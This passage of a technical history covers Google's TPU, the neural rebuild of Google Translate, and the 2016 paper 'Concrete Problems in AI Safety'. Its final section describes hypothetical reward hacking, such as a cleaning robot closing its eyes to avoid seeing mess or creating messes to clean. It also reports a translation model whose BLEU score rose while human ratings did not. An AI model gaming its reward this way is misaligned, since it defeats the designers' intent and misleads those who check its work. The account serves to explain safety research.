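Dean worried that demand for deep learning would grow faster than Google could supply computers for it. In a two-slide presentation, he told executives that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would need to double or triple its computing capacity worldwide. He later told Lewis-Kraus that this would have meant constructing new buildings.

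Dean's inputs are not public, but the basic arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Three minutes is 1/480 of a day, so with a billion users, about 2.1 million would be speaking at any moment on average, and more at busy times. Users expect an answer straight away, so Google could not save the work for quiet hours. The number of servers needed is the number of people speaking at once divided by the number one server can handle, but that second figure is missing, and the result depends heavily on it.

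Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, date the projection to 2013 and say that Google's data centres would have had to double. They do not name Dean as its source, but he co-wrote the paper. Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but had always decided against them, because the few programs that could use one ran almost for free on spare capacity in the data centres. The projected demand would instead have required Google to pay for new capacity.

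Google therefore started an urgent project to build its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The chip was for inference (running a network after training), and Google aimed for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost. For training, Google bought ordinary GPUs. The engineers took 15 months to design, test and build the TPU and get it working in data centres, where Google has used it since 2015.

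### Why rough arithmetic is enough

Much of the TPU's advantage comes from doing arithmetic less precisely. Lewis-Kraus illustrates this with a chip that multiplies 12 by 54 instead of 12.246 by 54.392. That gives 648 when the exact answer is about 666, an error of nearly 3%.

Before the network runs, software scales its numbers and rounds them to 8-bit integers, which can take 256 values. If the parameters in a layer lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding shifts each parameter by at most 0.004. A unit adds up many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel because some are upward and others downward. The TPU keeps the running totals at 32 bits, which prevents further rounding as they grow. A speech network only has to give the right sound a higher score than the others, so a small error in the scores seldom changes the answer.

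Jouppi and colleagues say 8 bits are "usually good enough" for inference. Training needs more precision, because each step changes a parameter only slightly and rounding to 256 values would erase many of those changes.

Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and for addition the area falls to 1/38. The engineers could therefore fit 65,536 small multipliers on one chip, in a 256 by 256 grid. Each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the chip runs at 700 million cycles per second, so its top speed is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second.

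In practice it was much slower than that, because on most networks the multipliers sat idle much of the time while parameters were fetched from memory. Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks that made up 95% of the TPUs' work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was about 29 times as fast as an Intel processor of the time and 15 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU. Its speed relative to the Intel chip ranged from 71 times on one network to 1.2 times on another, where it was no faster than the GPU.

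The GPU performed poorly partly because users needed quick answers. GPUs work best on large batches, but the first users in a batch have to wait while it fills. One of the six networks had to give nearly all its answers within about 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU produced 13,461 answers per second, 37% of its maximum without the limit. The TPU produced 225,000, or 80% of its maximum.

Google's engineers were testing their own chip, but they used real products rather than benchmarks chosen to favor it. They also compared it with hardware from 2015 and expected later GPUs to improve. Whether the TPU met its cost target is harder to check because Google kept its prices secret. Jouppi and colleagues used electricity as a stand-in for cost and found that servers with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as servers with GPUs, counting the power of the whole server.

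Dean told Lewis-Kraus that special-purpose hardware is normally a bad idea because it speeds up only one thing, but that neural networks are general enough to make it worthwhile. The TPU's early use supports him. Google built it because of a forecast about speech, but by July 2016 it was also running translation, part of the search engine's ranking system, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat a human champion at the board game Go.

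### Dean's later posts

In April 2018 Google split Giannandrea's job and gave Dean the AI half. Dean became Google's chief scientist in 2023, when Brain merged with DeepMind. He left in August 2026, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop, which Fortune (2026) describes as a public benefit corporation aimed at automating research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), his co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, who both worked on TensorFlow, and Quoc Le, Brain's first intern.

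## What the larger team took on by 2016: translation and AI safety research

In 2016 Brain rebuilt a whole consumer product for the first time: Google Translate, which had more than 500 million monthly users and handled 140 billion words a day. Within nine months, Brain and the Translate team had moved much of that traffic to a neural network. The same year, three Brain researchers helped write a widely cited paper on how AI systems could cause accidents.

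The old Translate was a phrase-based system. It cut a sentence into fragments, looked each one up in a huge table of likely translations, and applied rules to fix the endings and word order. It used little information about how one fragment related to the next, so the output sometimes resembled what Lewis-Kraus calls "a shaken bag of fridge magnets".

### Sequence to sequence

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and gives a fixed number of outputs. Sentences vary in length, and a translation is often longer or shorter than the original. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, got round this with a pair of networks. Both were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. Translation from English to French works like this:

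1. The first network reads the English words one by one and updates its numbers after each. The numbers it holds after the last word form a vector v, a list of 8,000 numbers that represents the whole sentence.
2. The second network starts from v and gives every French word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first.
3. Once the software has chosen a first word, the second network uses v and that word to give probabilities for the next one. This continues until the network produces a marker that ends the sentence.

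The probability of a whole translation y₁, …, yₙ of a sentence x is the product of these steps:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training on 12 million sentence pairs adjusted both networks to make the correct translations more probable. To translate a new sentence, the software looks for the most probable French translation. It can't check every possible translation, and choosing the most likely word at each step may lead to a poor sentence, so it keeps the best few partial translations as it goes.

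Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the words and short phrases in a machine translation also appear in a human one, on a scale up to 100. On a standard English-to-French test of news articles, five of these networks working together scored 34.8. A typical phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best one scored 37.0. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, from earlier in 2014, had already put a similar pair of networks inside a phrase-based system. The new result mattered because the networks translated without such a system, even though their vocabulary was limited to 80,000 French words and they lost points when a translation needed any other word.

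Sutskever and colleagues raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 by feeding in the English sentences backwards. They had no complete explanation, but reversing a sentence puts its first words right before the first words of the translation, which probably makes the start easier to learn.

Sutskever and colleagues were surprised to find no loss of quality on sentences of up to about 35 words and only a small loss on the longest ones. Lewis-Kraus, however, writes that the model did not work very well on sentences longer than about seven words. Other researchers had reported trouble with long sentences in similar networks, and the magazine may have mistakenly attributed their problem to this paper.

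### Rebuilding Google Translate

Hinton thought the follow-up work would take at least another five years. Mike Schuster, a Brain researcher, took it on. Le's code did not work with TensorFlow, and in the autumn of 2015 Dean assigned two engineers, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, to help. They needed two months just to reproduce the 2014 results. Schuster told Lewis-Kraus that even the people who had built the original did not always know why parts of it worked.

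In February 2016, at a meeting of Google Research's leaders in San Francisco, Dean and Corrado proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, that they replace his system with a neural network. Hundreds of engineers had worked on the old code over ten years. Hughes guessed that the change would take three years, but Dean said they could do it by the end of the year. Hughes doubted this but told his team that he would not be the one to say Dean couldn't do it.

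Google Translate made very little money, but the company cared about it partly because about half of the internet was in English, while only a fifth of the world's people spoke it. Good translation would help Google compete in India and in China, where Baidu had most of the search market.

A month later the team compared the two systems. Hughes suggested avoiding English to French, because the old system was already so good at it that any improvement would be hard to see. Schuster chose it anyway. Human raters scored sample translations from 0 to 6, and the new system's average was 0.4 points higher, about as much as the old one had gained over its lifetime. In mid-March Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

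Lewis-Kraus also reports a gain of seven BLEU points and puts the best English-to-French scores of the time in the high 20s. Neither figure fits the published results. The best phrase-based system had scored 37.0 two years earlier, and Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported 38.95 for a single network, only about two points higher. Google may have used its own test sentences, in which case the scores can't be compared. Or someone may have confused two comparisons, since Wu and colleagues do report a gain of 7.5 points over an earlier neural network.

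The project had three people until March and more than 30 by April, some from Brain and many from Translate. When Hughes asked whether they should request 1,000 more GPUs for training, Schuster said, "Why not 2,000?" They had the 2,000 GPUs ten days later. At least 20 people at a time were running week-long experiments, and strange faults kept appearing, such as when a model began dropping every number from the sentences it translated.

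### The new design

The 2014 method squeezed a whole sentence into one vector. The new system also used attention, which academic researchers had applied to translation that same year. Before producing each French word, the network gives every English word t a score sₜ for how relevant it is at that moment. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

It then takes the weighted average of the vectors xₜ for the English words, a = Σₜ pₜxₜ, and uses a to help choose the French word. The choice of each French word can therefore depend on a different part of the English sentence.

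Wu and colleagues also made the networks deeper, with eight layers to process the source sentence and eight to produce the translation. Simply stacking LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. They therefore added each layer's input to its output, so that a layer only has to learn what to change. This also lets the training signal reach the early layers more directly.

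To handle rare words, the system split text into common fragments called wordpieces. "Feud", for example, became "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces could spell almost anything, including names that weren't in the training data.

When the system searched for the best translation, the most probable one tended to be too short, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The team adjusted the scores for length and penalised translations that left parts of the original untranslated. Together these changes raised the BLEU score on one set of sentences from 30.3 to 31.4.

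Speed was a harder problem. In February the system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The Translate team added fake delays for a small share of users, who didn't notice when a translation took five times as long as usual but did notice when it took eight times as long. For busy languages such as French, Google could accept almost no slowdown.

By May the team had concluded that only TPUs, Google's new chips, would be fast enough. Chen asked Dean to reserve some. The chips did not work at first, and Wu spent two months working with a hardware engineer to find out why.

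The TPU's rough 8-bit arithmetic was especially risky here because an LSTM feeds each step's result into the next, so small errors can build up. Wu and colleagues kept the numbers within narrow limits during training, and the translations then scored the same on a TPU as with full precision. A machine with a TPU translated 6,003 test sentences in 384 seconds. The same machine took 1,322 seconds with its ordinary processors alone and 3,028 with a GPU. The GPU run was slow partly because the search kept moving data on and off the GPU.

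The TPU's time works out to an average of 0.06 seconds per sentence. That can't be compared directly with February's ten seconds, because the software can translate many sentences at once, which lowers the average more than it shortens any one user's wait. The improvement was still clearly large.

### How much better was it?

Wu and colleagues had people rate 500 sentences for each of six language pairs, again from 0 to 6.

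| Translation | Old system | New system | Human translators | Reported cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

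"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" summarises this as 60% fewer errors on average, but the figure doesn't come from counting errors. The percentages are the share of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. From English to French, for example, it gained 0.363 points out of a gap of 0.564, which is 64%. Measured against a perfect score of 6 instead, the new system closed between 25% of the gap (Chinese to English) and 49% (English to Spanish). That is still a large improvement for a product whose progress had slowed considerably.

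The test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues left longer passages and especially difficult cases for later. They also noticed that raters did not always fully understand the sentences. The test did not match how people used Translate, since Google had found that many typed in odd fragments instead of full sentences. A headline calling the translations indistinguishable from human ones annoyed Schuster, who had kept telling colleagues that the system was much better than before but not as good as people.

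### Baidu's paper and the launch

Baidu published a paper on neural translation in July 2015 and another in June 2016 that closely resembled Google's unfinished work. The second paper, *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2016), also used attention and many LSTM layers, with shortcuts between layers to make training easier. Zhou, Cao and colleagues worked in Beijing for Baidu Research, which Ng led. Their model was the first single neural network to beat the best phrase-based system on the English-to-French test.

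| BLEU, English to French | One network | Several networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, June 2016 | 37.7 | 40.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, September 2016 | 38.95 | 40.35 |

Both 2016 systems trained on three times as many sentences as the 2014 one. Baidu's combined score includes an extra step for handling unknown words. Even a single Baidu network scored 39.2 with that step, according to Wu and colleagues. The two companies were therefore about level on this public test, but it is weak evidence about their products, which they could train on much more data. Google's own collection was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the test's training data.

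When Baidu's paper came out, Schuster told his team, "It feels like someone looking through our shoulder." Lewis-Kraus writes that Google had reached similar scores in February and March and could perhaps have published first. Schuster had no regrets, saying, "Launching is more important than publishing."

On 7 September Google quietly switched 10% of its Chinese-to-English users to the new system. The paper followed in late September, and in November Google announced the change for translations between English and eight other languages. The announcement came nine months after the lunch in San Francisco, and Dean had been right about the deadline. But Schuster had started work earlier, soon after the 2014 paper.

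The design did not last long. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which keeps attention but drops the LSTMs, so it can process all the words of a sentence at once during training. In the 2025 profile *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Kantrowitz describes the transformer as the technology behind today's generative AI.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 while Wu was still debugging the TPUs, described five ways that learning systems could cause accidents. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

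*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. Much of the public debate was about superintelligent machines, a focus the paper said often led to vague speculation. Many researchers wanted to avoid the long-term question. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls that speakers at that summer's White House symposia often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he tried to set aside how powerful a system was and ask what could go wrong with it, since the same mistake could affect a system that plays video games or one as capable as a person.

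The paper's main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The first problem is negative side effects. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything the robot might damage. They could penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would have a reason to stop people from changing things too. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may do more harm than one that carries on.

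Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up could make new messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues connect some of these cases to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses might indicate how much it cleans, but if the designers reward it for using bleach, it could pour bleach down the drain.

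Brain's translation team may have run into a mild case of this. After ordinary training, Wu and colleagues trained their networks further to raise the BLEU score directly. The networks' combined score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44. They suggested that BLEU might not match what people value in a translation, but also that the gain was too small, or the 500-sentence sample too limited, for raters to detect a difference. They left the further training out of the tests on Google's own data.

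The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designers can recognise good work but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments in which a system sees its reward on only 10% of its attempts and must learn signs of success that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt.

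Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trying things. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can guard against dangers they know about, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is much harder for a system that runs a power grid, because nobody can list every possible failure.

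Finally, a system may meet conditions unlike those in its training. The paper calls this distributional shift. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. The worst cases are those where the system is wrong and confident. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy ones. Training on many kinds of recordings helped, and they cited Deep Speech 2, the Baidu system Amodei had worked on, as evidence.

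The paper proposes experiments but reports none, so it could not show that the problems were solvable. But it weakens Ng's argument that there was nothing productive to do yet, because some of its experiments were simple enough to start at once, such as teaching a program to move a block around a changing set of vases without telling it to avoid them. By the summer of 2017, Amodei and Christiano had also worked with DeepMind researchers on training systems from human preferences, which is directly relevant to oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still describes the list as commonly cited, but compares three of its problems with real cases to find what such a framework misses.

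### From Ng's lab to Brain

Amodei came to AI from biology. He had studied the retina for his doctorate at Princeton and then cancer proteins at Stanford, where he began to think that the problems were too complex for people to solve unaided. According to Kantrowitz, Ng contacted him while building the Baidu team. Some of the team hesitated because Amodei had no background in machine learning, but Greg Diamos, an early member, read his code and urged them to hire him. He joined in November 2014 and helped lead Deep Speech 2. At Baidu he saw how steadily performance improved as the team added data and computing power.

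Kantrowitz writes that turf battles and interference from China then drove people out and that the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment. He gave a much more positive account when he left Baidu, though the lab was only a small part of the organisation he led.

Amodei considered joining OpenAI but was unsure about it and went to Brain instead, where he stayed ten months. He told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016, so he must have reached Google in about September 2015. Safety was only part of his job there. He also worked on natural language processing, according to the biography for Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*.

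Brain supported "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which thanks the team for encouraging its publication, Corrado for detailed comments and Dean for helpful discussions. But the effort was tiny compared with product research. Three of Brain's roughly one hundred people co-wrote the safety paper, while the translation paper had 31 authors from Brain and Translate, and that project had 2,000 extra GPUs and a supply of scarce new chips.

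Amodei left for OpenAI within about a month of the paper's release. Safety research at OpenAI was also small. A year later, he and Christiano were its entire technical safety team, with a third person due to start within weeks.
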